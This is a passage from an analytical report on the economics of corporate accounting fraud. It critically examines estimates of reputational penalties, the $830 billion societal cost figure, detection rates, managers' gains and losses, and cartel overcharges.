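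The penalty was larger at companies that spent money on research or had a lot of intangible assets, which gives some support to the reputation explanation. Such companies depend heavily on trust, since it is hard to write a contract that covers everything a customer expects from a new product. But their share prices also depend most on expected growth, so investors lowering their growth expectations would produce the same pattern.

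The penalty was also larger where the share price had risen more during the fraud. Karpoff and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of how serious the fraud was. It could equally mean that the price was inflated by more than the write-offs revealed, in which case some of the "reputational" loss was a correction of that inflation.

Evidence from other offences helps a little. Karpoff and two co-authors found no important reputational loss after environmental violations, where most victims aren't the company's customers or lenders. This fits the idea that trading partners punish a company for cheating people like themselves. But the comparison doesn't resolve the problem of inflated growth, because a company that pollutes a river hasn't necessarily misled anyone about its profits.

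The reputational penalty's share of the fall also depends on how the correction is estimated. For 47 companies, Karpoff and colleagues estimated it from both restated earnings and write-offs. The penalty made up 72% of the fall with restated earnings and 47% with write-offs. The researchers prefer write-offs partly because that method gives the lower figure.

Some errors make the estimated reputational penalty too small. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their case ended, and the study leaves out any losses after their shares stopped trading. Many write-offs are also unrelated to the fraud, so the correction is too large and the study attributes too little of the loss to reputation. The reputational penalty is probably larger than the legal penalties, but the figure of 7.5 times is much less certain than it sounds. For 78 of the 384 companies, the method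 found no reputational penalty.

### How $830 billion is put together

Dyck and colleagues assume that a detected fraud costs a company 25% of its equity value and an undetected one costs 10.9%. They use these percentages as multipliers to estimate the total cost of fraud.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detected frauds | 0.33 × 25% | 8.3% |
| Undetected frauds | 0.67 × 10.9% | 7.3% |
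| Cost of an average fraud | 8.3% + 7.3% | 15.6% of the company's value |
| Cost across all companies | 15.6% × 10% committing fraud | 1.6% of total equity value a year |
| In 2004 | 1.6% × $16 trillion | $254 billion |
| In 2021 | 1.6% × about $52 trillion | $830 billion |

The study's 95% interval is 1.2% to 2.2% of equity value. This reflects only uncertainty about how many companies commit fraud, and is calculated as if the 15.6% cost were exact. The 2021 figure also rests on the assumption that fraud was still as common, costly and hard to detect as it had been around the turn of the century. *Fraud Power Laws* cites the same study for losses of "$0.83 trillion to $1.14 trillion", which presents the central estimate as a minimum.

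The 25% comes from Karpoff and colleagues. Dyck and colleagues describe it in their introduction as the fall in equity value when a fraud comes to light, and later as the loss of reputation. Only the first description includes the correction of an inflated price, but both happen to give about the same number. The average fall on the first day of news was 25.2%, and the loss of reputation, at two thirds of the average total fall of 38.1%, was 25.3%.

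The 25% figure may be too high for the frauds behind the 10% prevalence estimate, because those were identified from shareholder lawsuits, while Karpoff and colleagues studied cases that regulators chose to pursue. In the earlier study of who exposes fraud, which used similar lawsuits, share prices fell by 20% in the two days around the revelation, including the correction of the inflated price. If two thirds of that fall reflected reputation, the reputational loss would be about 13%, though later bad news would add to it.

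### Why 10.9% is a weak estimate of hidden costs

A fraud can cost a company money even if nobody outside learns of it. For 20 years, the Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss from 1990, using accounting tricks and a series of bad acquisitions. According to Dyck and colleagues, the acquisitions alone cost $300 million.

The cost of undetected fraud is hard to measure, so Dyck and colleagues estimate it from the share returns of companies with a high Beneish manipulation score. *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013) reports that these companies earned 10.9% a year less than companies with low scores, after adjusting for four common influences on share returns. Dyck and colleagues treat this shortfall as the cost.

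A high score is weak evidence of fraud. Dyck and colleagues report that the score marked 18% of companies as manipulators each year from 1997 to 2005, but they estimate that 10% of large companies commit fraud. Unless fraud was much more common among smaller companies, many high scorers were presumably honest. Some would have had low returns for ordinary reasons, such as customers who were slow to pay.

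Beneish and colleagues also offer an explanation for the low returns that has little to do with hidden costs. They find the score works because it predicts changes in *accruals*, the part of reported earnings that the company hasn't yet received in cash. Investors seem to overpay for earnings that won't last, and the price falls once they notice. If so, much of the 10.9% is another correction of an inflated price.

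Dyck and colleagues must assume that share prices reflect even secret information, at least in the medium term, because otherwise hidden costs would never show up in returns. But if prices reflected secrets immediately, false accounts would not mislead investors. There must therefore be a delay, during which the price is inflated. The later fall in price combines the correction of that inflation with any real cost of the fraud, and returns alone can't separate the two.

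According to a footnote in the Andersen study, the 10.9% would be too high if companies cut back their misreporting in the following year, since the return would then include a correction. It could also be too low. If only half of the high scorers were committing fraud and the other half had normal returns, the shortfall per fraud would be 21.8%.

A paper co-written by Beneish concludes that his score is still the most economically useful fraud predictor for investors (Vlahakis 2022, *M-Score model remains most viable means of predicting corporate fraud*). This may well be true, but investors only need to know that companies with high scores tend to do badly, while estimating the cost of fraud also requires knowing why.

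### Does the method count long frauds more than once?

The 10% prevalence figure counts a fraud in every year it continues, but the 25% loss happens only once, when the fraud comes to light. Multiplying the two figures therefore counts the loss from a two-year fraud twice.

The class-action frauds that Dyck and colleagues recorded lasted 1.9 years on average, so dividing the detected part of the cost by 1.9 removes the repetition. That part falls from 0.85% of equity value a year to 0.44%, and the total from 1.59% to 1.18%. The 10.9% is already an annual figure, so it doesn't need this adjustment.

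But the original calculation also leaves out the costs of detected frauds before they were detected, which should have been the same as for any other hidden fraud. Adding 10.9% a year for these frauds raises the total to 1.55%, close to the original figure.

| Version | Share of equity value a year | 2021 total |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.59% | $830 billion |
| 25% charged once per detected fraud | 1.18% | about $620 billion |
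| The same, with hidden costs before detection | 1.55% | about $810 billion |
| 25% charged once, with no hidden costs | 0.44% | about $230 billion |

The third version is the most consistent, but more than 70% of it comes from the 10.9% figure, the weakest number in the calculation. Without that figure, the estimate falls to about $230 billion.

Whether hidden costs are counted affects how much fraud the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have to prevent to justify its cost. Dyck and colleagues put the cost of complying with the Act at $19.9 billion a year in 2004. On their figures, reducing the share of companies committing fraud by one percentage point would save $25 billion, which is more than the cost of compliance. Without the hidden costs, each percentage point would save only about $7 billion, and the Act would have to reduce the share by almost three points to break even.

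### What shareholders lose and what everybody loses

A shareholder's loss is a loss to society only if nobody else gains from it. In a hypothetical case, a company has 10 million shares worth $10 each. False accounts push the price up to $12, which adds $20 million to the company's market value. While the price is high, shareholders sell 2 million shares to new investors.

The sellers gain $2 a share, or $4 million, and the buyers lose the same amount when the truth comes out. The other 8 million shares rise in value by $16 million and then fall by the same amount, so their owners neither gain nor lose. The correction lowers the company's market value by $20 million without destroying any value.

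Suppose the company also spent $10 million on a factory it didn't need, to make its invented sales believable. The factory is worthless, so the labour and materials that went into it were wasted. When the fraud comes to light, customers leave and the company loses $8 million of future profit, $5 million of which goes to rivals. The company also pays $2 million to settle a lawsuit, of which $1.5 million goes to the investors who overpaid and $0.5 million to lawyers.

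| Part of the fall | Loss in market value | Transferred or never real | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Wasted factory | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Customers who leave | $8 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Settlement | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $40 million | $26.5 million | $13.5 million |

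The company's market value falls by $40 million, but only $13.5 million of that is destroyed rather than transferred to others. No study has measured the real proportion, which could be higher or lower.

Karpoff and colleagues' split does not match the one between destroyed and transferred value. Some of the reputational penalty is a gain to competitors, or to lenders who charge more interest than the risk requires. Their method also counts the write-off of a useless factory as part of the "correction", although the money spent on it was wasted. The $830 billion is therefore not a measure of value destroyed, even if every number in the calculation is right.

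The total also omits losses to anyone other than shareholders. Dyck and colleagues list lenders, employees, suppliers, customers who paid in advance, the tax authorities and competitors harmed by the scandal. Enron's creditors, for example, were owed an estimated $63 billion and in 2006 expected to recover about a fifth of it, which would mean a loss of roughly $50 billion. Dyck and colleagues also leave out the effect of fraud on the share prices of honest companies.

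### Hiring and investing to keep up appearances

Real data show waste like that of the factory. Kedia and Philippon (2006), in *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, argue that a company can't pass as successful just by inventing high profits, because investors can also see how many people it employs. If successful companies are hiring, it has to hire too.

Their model makes this precise. A company with productivity θ and n workers earns

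profit = min(n, θ) − w × n,

where w is the wage. Workers beyond θ add nothing, so an honest company hires exactly θ of them. Suppose that the wage is 0.5, a strong company has productivity 100 and a weak one has 60. The strong company hires 100 workers and earns 50. An honest weak company hires 60 and earns 30.

If the weak company wants to pass as strong, it must also hire 100 workers. It still produces only 60, so it earns 10 after paying wages of 50, and must invent 40 to report a profit of 50. Half of the invented profit covers the gap between what a weak and a strong company would honestly earn, and the other half covers the wages of the 40 surplus workers. Those workers are paid, but the economy loses whatever they would have produced elsewhere.

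Kedia and Philippon test the idea on American companies that restated their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002. They had dates for 539 companies and compared each with others of similar age and initial size in the same industry. During the misreported period, which lasted five quarters on average, employment grew 4.1 percentage points a year faster at the misreporting companies than at the comparison companies, and the stock of property, plant and equipment grew 4.4 points faster. Afterwards, that stock grew 5.6 points more slowly, and employment growth also dropped sharply.

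For a company with 10,000 employees, an extra 4.1 percentage points of job growth a year over five quarters comes to about 500 jobs. Enron was an extreme example. Its assets nearly tripled between 1997 and 2000, to $65.5 billion, and its workforce fell from a peak of more than 20,000 to about 500 by 2006.

The pattern is clear, but it is harder to show that false accounts caused the extra hiring. The misreporting companies were already growing quickly before they began to misreport. When Kedia and Philippon compared them with companies whose market value had been growing at a similar rate, hiring and investment were about the same in both groups. Kedia and Philippon take this as a sign that the misreporting companies successfully imitated the others, but the result would look the same if fast-growing companies hire a lot whether or not they misreport.

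Two other findings support their explanation. Companies with larger misstatements had more excess growth during the fraud and shrank more afterwards. The results also hold for restatements announced before the stock market fell in 2000, so the crash doesn't explain why the companies shrank. Neither rules out that the most ambitious companies both expand too fast and lie the most.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra spending was wasted. Measured productivity hardly changed when the misreporting ended. But false accounts had inflated the earlier sales figures, so Kedia and Philippon infer that true productivity probably rose once the companies shed workers and equipment. This is plausible, but nobody has used it to estimate the waste in dollars. They draw the same general conclusions in the published version, *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting* (2009).

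### A few enormous frauds

All these estimates rely on averages, which a few very large cases can distort. Companies in Karpoff and colleagues' study lost $397 million on average, but the median loss was $21 million. One fine against WorldCom made up 45% of the total fines in the study, although WorldCom ended up paying much less. Two settlements, by Cendant and AOL Time Warner, made up 60% of the total companies paid to shareholders.

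*Fraud Power Laws* examines 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate overstatements of earnings. When each misstatement is measured relative to the company's assets, the largest 20% account for 92% of the total, so the average misstatement in the top fifth is 46 times as large as the average among the rest.

The sizes roughly follow a *power law*. Above a certain point, the chance that a misstatement exceeds size x is

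Pr(size > x) = C × x^(−ζ),

where C is a constant and ζ, the tail index, shows how quickly large cases become rare. The estimate is ζ = 0.65. Among misstatements above any large size, about 64% are more than twice that size (2^(−0.65)), and 22% are more than ten times that size. With an index of 1, which is typical of city populations, the figures would be 50% and 10%.

When the index is below 1, a true power law has no finite average. Real misstatements can't grow without limit, so their average is finite, but the sample average doesn't converge in the usual way as the sample grows. One new fraud the size of WorldCom can change it more than hundreds of ordinary cases. An interval such as 1.2% to 2.2% of equity value is therefore too narrow, because it treats the cost of an average fraud as known.

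Because a few large frauds account for most of the money, the two thirds of frauds that go undetected may involve much less than two thirds of it. Suppose the 20 largest of 100 frauds account for 92% of the misstated money. If 33 frauds are detected at random, about 67% of the money stays hidden. If those 33 include all of the largest 20, less than 7% does. The second case is probably closer to the truth because large frauds are harder to conceal, but even a few undetected large frauds could raise the hidden share substantially.

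Shareholders' losses may vary less from fraud to fraud than the size of the misstatements does, because even a small misstatement can destroy a lot of trust. But many hidden frauds may be tiny, so it is risky to assume that each one costs a fixed percentage of the company's value.

### Why $830 billion is not what fraudsters earn

The 25% is value that a company loses because it got caught, so it is a reason for the company not to commit fraud. The calculation does not measure any gain. If customers leave, the company's rivals benefit, including the honest ones.

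The 10.9% is no better as a measure of what fraudsters earn. Any part of it that reflects hidden costs is money that companies waste on cover-ups like Olympus's acquisitions. If some of it reflects an inflated share price coming back down, the people who gained are those who sold in time, and most of them may not have known that the accounts were false.

People who commit fraud sometimes profit, but their gains can be much smaller than the losses they cause. The $830 billion figure therefore doesn't measure what an honest company gives up by not cheating.

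## Whether misreporting pays the firm and its managers

A fraud pays on average if the expected gain from getting away with it is larger than the expected loss from getting caught. It breaks even when

(1 − p) × gain = p × net loss if caught,

where p is the detection likelihood. The net loss is how far behind the company ends up after it has given back whatever it gained.

A company that inflates its market value by $1 keeps the dollar if nobody finds out. If it gets caught, it loses that dollar and another $3.08 in legal penalties and lost reputation, based on the losses that Karpoff and colleagues measured. Fraud therefore roughly breaks even when the probability of getting caught, p, satisfies 1 − p = 3.08p, which gives p = 1 / 4.08, or 24.5%.

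| Estimate of detection | Likelihood | Expected result per $1 of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen study | 33% | −$0.35 |
| Zakolyukina, over five years | 13.9% | +$0.43 |
| Celentano and colleagues, over five years | 10% | +$0.59 |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | 3.5% | +$0.86 |

So fraud loses money if the Andersen study is right about detection, and pays if any of the others is.

### How far to trust the 25%

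The break-even rate is the correction of inflated accounts divided by the total fall in value, so any error in estimating the correction directly affects the rate. The alternatives below use the same study's figures.

| Assumption | Break-even detection |
|---|---|
| As measured | 24.5% |
| Only companies that survived the case | 19% |
| Median correction and median fall in value | 8% |
| Correction twice as large as estimated | 49% |
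| No reputational penalty | 73% |

If false accounts also raised investors' hopes of growth, the correction could well be twice the estimate, and fraud would pay even with a one-third chance of detection. But the median correction was $1.7 million and the median fall in value was $21.5 million, so a typical company seems to have risked a large loss to inflate its value by a small amount.

The loss and the likelihood also come from different kinds of cases. The $3.08 comes from cases that regulators pursued, while the one-third figure comes mostly from restatements, many of which investors barely notice. A 2018 draft by Amiram and colleagues reports that share prices fell by an average of 0.57% when companies announced restatements. In the regulators' cases, share prices fell by 25% at the first news.

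Suppose a third of frauds come to light, but only a fifth of those lead to a regulator's case, with the full $3.08 loss. The other discovered frauds cost the company only its dollar of inflation. The expected gain is then 0.67 × $1 − 0.067 × $3.08, or about $0.46. So when a third of frauds are detected, fraud loses money only if most discoveries cost the company as much as a regulator's case. Discovery of a large fraud may be that expensive, but most restatements clearly are not.

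Karpoff and colleagues made their own rough estimate of the detection rate, 40%, by comparing 585 enforcement actions with 1,455 restatements. At that rate, fraud would lose $0.64 per dollar. But the comparison leaves out misreporting that nobody corrected, so 40% is almost certainly too high. They also warn that solid information on detection doesn't exist.

### When a higher share price helps the company

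The biggest flaw in the example is that it treats a dollar of market value as a dollar for the company. A higher share price benefits shareholders who sell, but the company gains only if it issues shares or uses the price in some other way.

The earlier hypothetical company has 10 million shares, and its false accounts raise the price from $10 to $12, inflating its market value by $20 million. If it issues no shares, it gains nothing from the higher price, so any chance of getting caught gives the fraud an expected loss.

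If the company sells 1 million new shares at $12, it raises $2 million more than at the honest price. Getting caught would cost it about $62 million (3.08 × $20 million) on top of the price correction, so the fraud breaks even at a detection likelihood of 2 / 62, or about 3%. To break even at a likelihood of 14%, the company would have to sell about 4.3 million new shares, and at a likelihood of one third, double its share count. On these figures, inflating the share price is a poor way for most companies to raise money.

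Companies can also benefit by borrowing on better terms, paying for acquisitions with overpriced shares or putting off a bankruptcy. A company close to failure has little left to lose, since one worth $5 million can't lose $62 million. In the 2008 study, 34% of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the study period. The enforcement period averaged more than four years, so much of the penalty may also come too late to deter a company that needs cash immediately.

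### A model in which false profits buy cheaper finance

Celentano and colleagues study one of these benefits in a May 2026 working paper. They model a company that invests, saves and sometimes raises money from outsiders, who offer better terms if it reports higher profits. The company can therefore gain by inflating its profits even if it ignores its share price.

A company that inflates its profit must keep adding to the overstatement to sustain the higher figure, because reported profit is true profit plus the *change* in the accumulated overstatement. If true profit is $100 million a year and the company adds $5 million of overstatement, it reports $105 million. To report $105 million again the next year, it must add another $5 million. If it instead removes the first $5 million from its books that year, it reports only $95 million.

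Adding to the overstatement has a cost, because the company has to fabricate documents and pay people to go along with them. This cost rises with the square of the change, so building up an overstatement twice as fast costs four times as much a year. Most companies in the model therefore build it up gradually.

The benefit comes through the cost of finance, which for a company that has not been caught is

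cost per dollar raised = $1.40 × e^(−1.82 × reported profit as a share of assets).

A company reporting no profit gives up $1.40 for each dollar it raises, and one reporting a profit of 5% of assets gives up $1.28. Each extra percentage point of reported profit lowers this cost by about 1.8%, or roughly 2.5 cents for a company starting from no profit. Companies in the data that raised money raised an average of 48% of their assets. A company raising that much would save about 1.2% of its assets by overstating profit by one percentage point.

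Each year, 2.1% of misreporting companies get caught, or one for every 48 years of misreporting. A caught company faces three consequences:

- It pays a fine of about 1.2% of assets, or $53 million for a company of average size.
- Outsiders charge it 0.2% more for finance than its true profits would justify.
- It can't misreport while under scrutiny, which lasts 3.1 years on average.

Losing the ability to misreport is by far the most costly of these. The fine is about as large as the saving from that one round of financing.

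Small, productive companies with little cash have the most to gain from misreporting, because they have good investments to make and need outsiders' money to fund them. Large companies with plenty of cash gain little, because they can pay for their own investments.

### What a ban would cost companies

Celentano and colleagues then change the rules and compare the outcomes. The table shows selected results relative to their baseline.

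| Change to the model | Average company value | Investment rate | Share of companies misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misreporting possible | −3.1% | −7.5% | −100% |
| Permanent scrutiny once caught | −1.2% | −16.3% | −98% |
| Detection rate doubled | +0.4% | −0.2% | −30% |
| No fine | −0.1% | 0.0% | +2% |
| Cost of finance half as sensitive to profits | −4.6% | −17.2% | +10% |
| Cost of finance twice as sensitive to profits | +5.0% | +0.6% | −79% |

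Prohibiting misreporting lowers the average company's value by 3.1%. It also reduces yearly investment from 15.4% of the capital stock to 14.3%, because honest companies pay more for outside financing.

The paper uses the experiment with permanent scrutiny to divide the 3.1%. It attributes 1.2 points to caught companies permanently losing the ability to misreport, and the other 1.9 points to the value of having the option to misreport when circumstances favor it. But the 1.2 points probably include more than the losses of the few companies that get caught, because permanent scrutiny also deters nearly all the others from misreporting and reduces investment by more than a complete ban does.

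Doubling the detection rate raises the average value because fewer companies then carry a costly overstatement, and across all companies this slightly outweighs the harm from stronger enforcement. Any one company would still prefer weaker enforcement for itself. The 3.1% is also an average over companies in different circumstances, so it doesn't measure what a company earns by starting a fraud.

When false profits get a company better financing terms, its gain comes at the expense of lenders and new shareholders, who receive less than they would if they knew the truth. The 3.1% measures only what the company's owners gain. It doesn't subtract those investors' losses, the cost of enforcement or any wider harm, so it can't show that misreporting is good for the economy.

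### The assumptions behind the 3.1%

The 3.1% estimate comes from an unpublished model and depends heavily on some of its assumptions. One is that investors believe reported profits, even though companies in the model routinely inflate them. Celentano and colleagues infer from the data that about 38% of companies misreport, and in their simulation 49% do. Real lenders who knew this would discount every company's reported profits, so misreporting would gain a company less, and honest companies would get worse financing terms because others lie. Celentano and colleagues suggest letting the terms of finance depend on how common misreporting is, but leave this to later work.

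The $1.40 cost of raising a dollar is also hard to believe. The paper treats it mostly as value that passes to outside investors, not as a fee, but a company would need extraordinarily profitable projects to accept such terms. The figure affects the result because the benefit of lying is a percentage of it. If finance cost 14 cents per dollar raised, a 1.8% reduction would save a quarter of a cent instead of 2.5 cents. Refitting the model with a lower cost would change its other parameters too, so the 3.1% might not fall as much as this suggests.

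The most important parameter is how strongly reported profits affect the cost of finance, as the last two rows of the table show. The paper estimates it mainly from the correlation between overstating profits and raising outside money at companies that later got caught. That correlation is only 0.12, and it could also arise because fast-growing companies need a lot of money and, for unrelated reasons such as executives' bonuses, tend to overstate their profits.

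### Are the penalties small or large?

In the 2026 model, fines and stigma hardly matter. Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that a company caught misreporting loses about 25% of its value from damage to its reputation alone.

The two studies' estimates of legal penalties are roughly similar. In the model, a caught company has overstated its assets by 4.8% and pays a fine of 1.2%, or about 25 cents per dollar of overstatement. In the 2008 study, fines and settlements came to about 49 cents per dollar of assets written off. The difference is not dramatic given how rough the conversions are in both studies.

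The main disagreement is about reputation. It is partly a difference in labels, because the 2008 study counts more expensive financing as part of lost reputation, while in the model it results from the company no longer being able to misreport. But the option to misreport is worth only 3.1% of the average company's value in the model, so the difference in labels can't explain most of a 25% loss.

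The studies also cover different companies. Celentano and colleagues use restatements that appear to correct deliberate overstatements, many of which regulators never pursue. They require seven years of data for each company, which would exclude some that collapsed soon after getting caught. Both choices should make the consequences look milder than in the 2008 study.

Most importantly, the model has no customers or suppliers who might leave. It estimates the penalty from how companies invest and finance themselves after getting caught. It seems to miss something even about financing, since real companies raised outside money in 22% of the years after detection, compared with 29% in the model. Celentano and colleagues suggest that lost customers and departing executives may explain the gap.

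Both studies could therefore be right about what they measure, but the model is not good evidence that reputational losses are small. Including those losses in the model could easily reverse its main result. With a 2.1% chance of detection each year, a 25% loss costs a misreporting company about 0.5% of its value a year. If companies misreport 38% of the time, that is 0.2% a year. Discounted at 8%, the cost comes to 2.5% of the company's value, which would cancel most of the 3.1% gain. At the 1.5% rate used in the model, it comes to 13%. Companies facing such losses would misreport less, so the true cost would be lower, but they would also gain less.

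### What happens to managers who get caught

People who decide to commit fraud risk their own jobs and money. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracks all 2,206 people whom regulators identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and employers had explicitly fired most of them.

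Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more and if the company was better governed. Many also lost money on their own shares, paid fines to the SEC or faced restrictions on future employment. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28% of the managers, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

Some of the 93% would have left anyway, since enforcement took 57 months on average. If 10% of executives leave in an ordinary year, about 40% would have left over that period. Even so, regulators' targets faced severe consequences in those years.

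If 3.5% to 7% of misreporting leads to a regulator's case, and 28% of the people named in those cases face criminal charges, a manager who misreports has about a 1% to 2% chance of being charged. The chance is presumably higher for anyone running a large fraud. Even a small risk of prison may deter a manager who stands to gain only a slightly larger bonus.

For ordinary misreporting, an executive's expected cost can be very low. In Zakolyukina's model, it is at most 1.2% of the executive's retirement wealth over five years, and only about 15% of those caught lose their jobs. That 15% doesn't contradict the 93% job-loss figure, because her cases include many restatements that no regulator pursued.

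### Do managers come out ahead?

A manager who loses her job over fraud may still have gained more from it than she lost. Amiram and colleagues compared gains and losses for executives in serious cases between 2003 and 2016. They estimate that 32.9% had a net gain even though the misconduct was discovered.

Their 2018 draft covers 499 executives and illustrates the method with the case of OCZ Technology's chief financial officer, whom the SEC charged with accounting fraud.

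| Item | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Performance pay | +$0.10 million |
| Profit from selling shares and options | +$0.72 million |
| Rise in the value of shares he kept | +$3.77 million |
| Fall in the value of those shares | −$7.09 million |
| Lost future earnings | −$0.40 million |
| Fines and repaid profits | −$0.13 million |
| Total | −$3.03 million |

The draft gives his total loss as $3.55 million, which doesn't match its own items, but he lost money either way.

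The method surely overstates the gains, because it attributes all performance pay and trading profits to the misconduct, and an honest executive would have earned some of that money. The draft put the share who came out ahead at 25.9%. Leaving out performance pay lowered this to 16.8%, and leaving out gains on unsold shares lowered it to 14.2%.

A more serious problem is that many of the executives may have done nothing wrong. In the published study, the share who came out ahead was 43.5% for restatements, 27.7% for class actions and 8.1% for SEC cases. For the restatements, Amiram and colleagues assumed that the chief executive and the finance chief were responsible, and they excluded any case with a lawsuit or an SEC action. Nearly half the class actions had been dismissed. Executives were least likely to come out ahead in the SEC cases, where the evidence of fraud is strongest, but that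 group has only 37 people, three of whom came out ahead.

Even 8.1% may be too high. The SEC group leaves out executives under Justice Department investigation, because the researchers couldn't assign a dollar value to prison time, and those executives probably had the worst outcomes.

### Were managers punished less after 2003?

The draft cites several commentators who believe that enforcement became lax after 2003, as the authorities shifted their attention to terrorism and prosecutors began settling with companies instead of charging individuals. It reports that 39% of executives lost their jobs, compared with 93% in the earlier study by Karpoff and colleagues.

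Punishment may have become lighter, but this comparison is not evidence of it. The 93% covers people whom regulators had named, over an enforcement period of almost five years. The 39% includes many executives whom nobody had accused, and counts only departures from one year before the discovery to two years after it. Amiram and colleagues have no cases from before 2003, so they can't measure a change. Measuring one would require following the same kind of case for the same length of time in both periods.

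Executives' later careers suggest that the job market still punished them. Of those who lost their jobs, 64% found another, usually at a small private company.

### The break-even rate for managers

Facing a 31% chance of detection, more than half of the executives in the published study would expect to gain from committing fraud. This assumes that each could predict exactly how much they would gain and how much they would lose if caught.

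Dividing the average gain by the average cost of getting caught, both taken from the 2018 draft, gives a break-even rate for managers.

| Group | Executives | Average gain | Average cost if caught | Break-even detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cases | 37 | $5.3 million | $20.0 million | 27% |
| Class actions | 253 | $13.4 million | $38.5 million | 35% |
| Restatements | 209 | $6.9 million | $13.5 million | 51% |
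| All | 499 | $10.1 million | $26.7 million | 38% |

At a detection likelihood of one third, fraud would pay the average executive, who breaks even at 38%, but not the company, which breaks even at 24.5%. However, the company figure comes from regulators' cases, and executives in SEC cases break even at nearly the same rate, 27%. The gap therefore does not prove that fraud is a conflict between managers and owners.

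Expected gains also varied widely among the executives in the SEC cases. With a 25% chance of detection, a few large gains pull up the average, and only 22% of the executives would have expected to gain. The share rises to 70% with a 5% chance of detection.

### Why fraud can pay a manager and harm the company

Better evidence of a conflict comes from how gains and losses are shared. The earlier example of a chief executive with 1% of her company left out personal punishment. With that included, a manager who owns a share s of the company profits from a fraud if

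her personal gain > p × her personal cost if caught + s × the company's expected loss.

Suppose a fraud would bring a manager $2 million, with a 10% chance that she is caught and loses $5 million in pay and fines. Suppose also that the company's expected loss is $40 million and she owns 1% of it. Her expected cost is $0.5 million from the risk of being caught plus $0.4 million from her shares, which leaves her an expected gain of $1.1 million. She would expect to lose money only if she owned more than 3.75% of the company.

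Share ownership is a good safeguard only if the manager can't sell before the price falls. A manager with many shares also has more to gain from a high price. In Zakolyukina's paper, executives profit by leaving before the price falls back, and a large shareholding may give someone planning to do that a reason to cheat. Celentano and colleagues cite a model by Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi in which paying managers in shares leads them to hide bad news and choose poor investments to keep up the pretence.

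When shareholders sue, the company or its insurer generally pays the settlement, so Amiram and colleagues assume in their draft that it costs the executives nothing. The executives who came out ahead by their calculation had usually kept their jobs (only 7% were fired) and owned less of the company's stock than the others. This is partly a result of how they calculated it, since job losses and falling share values are the main costs they count, but it does show which penalties hurt managers most.

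The conflict between managers and owners could also make fraud less common than owners would like, particularly at companies that need outside money and have a manager with a good career to protect. In the model by Celentano and colleagues, misreporting benefits owners by making finance cheaper, and nobody loses a job over it. A real manager might refuse to risk their job for a gain that goes mostly to shareholders.

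### Cutting investment instead of lying

Ending misreporting doesn't necessarily make the company better off, because managers may distort investment instead, as in the model by Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina.

A hypothetical manager is $5 million short of her profit target. She can invent the profit or cancel a $5 million research project that would have earned $8 million in today's money. Cancelling the project costs the company $3 million. Inventing the profit would cost it about $15 million if detected, using the 2008 penalty of $3.08 per dollar. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is $1.5 million, half the cost of cancelling the project.

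If regulators make lying impossible and the manager still has to hit her target, she cancels the research project and the company ends up $1.5 million worse off than if she had lied. With a 20% chance of detection, lying and canceling cost the company about the same. If the chance is higher, the company is better off if she cancels.

The example covers only the effects on the company. Investors benefit from accurate accounts because they no longer overpay for shares or lend on terms that are too generous. Stopping misreporting can therefore improve investors' information while making investment worse. Investment suffers because managers are rewarded for short-term profits, and policing the accounts leaves those rewards in place.

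Celentano and colleagues also find that a ban harms investment, but for a different reason. In their study, companies invest less because honest accounts make outside money more expensive, whereas the manager in the example cuts a good project to meet a target. The two effects could occur together, so a company that stopped misreporting might raise less money and spend it less well.

Less investment isn't always a loss, though. Kedia and Philippon's evidence suggests that misreporting companies hire and invest too much to look successful, in which case stopping them would save resources. Even in the model by Celentano and colleagues, a ban on misreporting raises average true profits by 40%, from about 1.7% to 2.3% of assets, which would make sense if some of the lost investment had earned very little. Whether ending misreporting helps or harms the economy depends on how much of the lost investment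 was productive, and the 7.5% fall doesn't show that.

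## Gains and detection in price-fixing, bribery and insider trading

Price-fixing, bribery and insider trading bring in money more directly than false accounts do. A cartel charges more on every sale, a bribe wins a contract, and an insider buys shares just before they rise. Most of the gain is a transfer from customers, taxpayers or other investors, and researchers can try to measure it from prices, contracts and trades. The gain from false accounts is hard to measure because they help a company only indirectly, for example by making finance cheaper.

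Price-fixing, foreign bribery and insider trading are legally distinct from accounting fraud. Price-fixing is an agreement between competitors, and it is illegal even if nobody lies about it. Foreign bribery is paying another country's officials to win business. Insider trading is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty. A company that hides such an offence from its shareholders may also commit securities fraud, as Sotheby's did.

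### How much cartels overcharge

The *overcharge* is the amount a cartel adds to the price, as a percentage of the price that competition would have produced:

overcharge = (cartel price − competitive price) / competitive price.

If a product would cost $100 under competition and the cartel charges $120, the overcharge is 20%. The extra $20 passes from the buyer to the seller. Other buyers don't buy the product at the higher price, and the value they would have got from it is lost.

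Nobody observes the competitive price while the cartel is running, so researchers have to estimate it. The simplest method uses the price before the cartel began. If raw material costs rose at the same time, researchers using this method will also attribute the resulting price increase to the cartel.

The largest surveys of cartel overcharges are by the economist John Connor. *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices?*, which he wrote with Robert Lande, found a mean overcharge of 49% in economic studies and 31% in American court verdicts, with medians of 25% and 22%. Connor's 2024 update covers 709 cartels and again has a median of 25%, with a median of 21% for 2000 to 2019, according to *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* by Padilla, Andreu and colleagues.

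Boyer and Kotchoni (2015) argue in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* that these figures are too high. They analysed 1,119 cartel episodes from Connor's database, in which overcharges ranged from zero to 1,800%, with a raw mean of 45.5% and a raw median of 23%. About a third of the episodes involved no proof or admission of guilt, and the estimates came from sources as different as court records and newspapers.

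They modelled how each estimate depended on the cartel, such as its length and location, and on how and where the estimate was published. Removing the part that seemed to come from the method or the source lowered the mean to 15.5% and the median to 16.0%.

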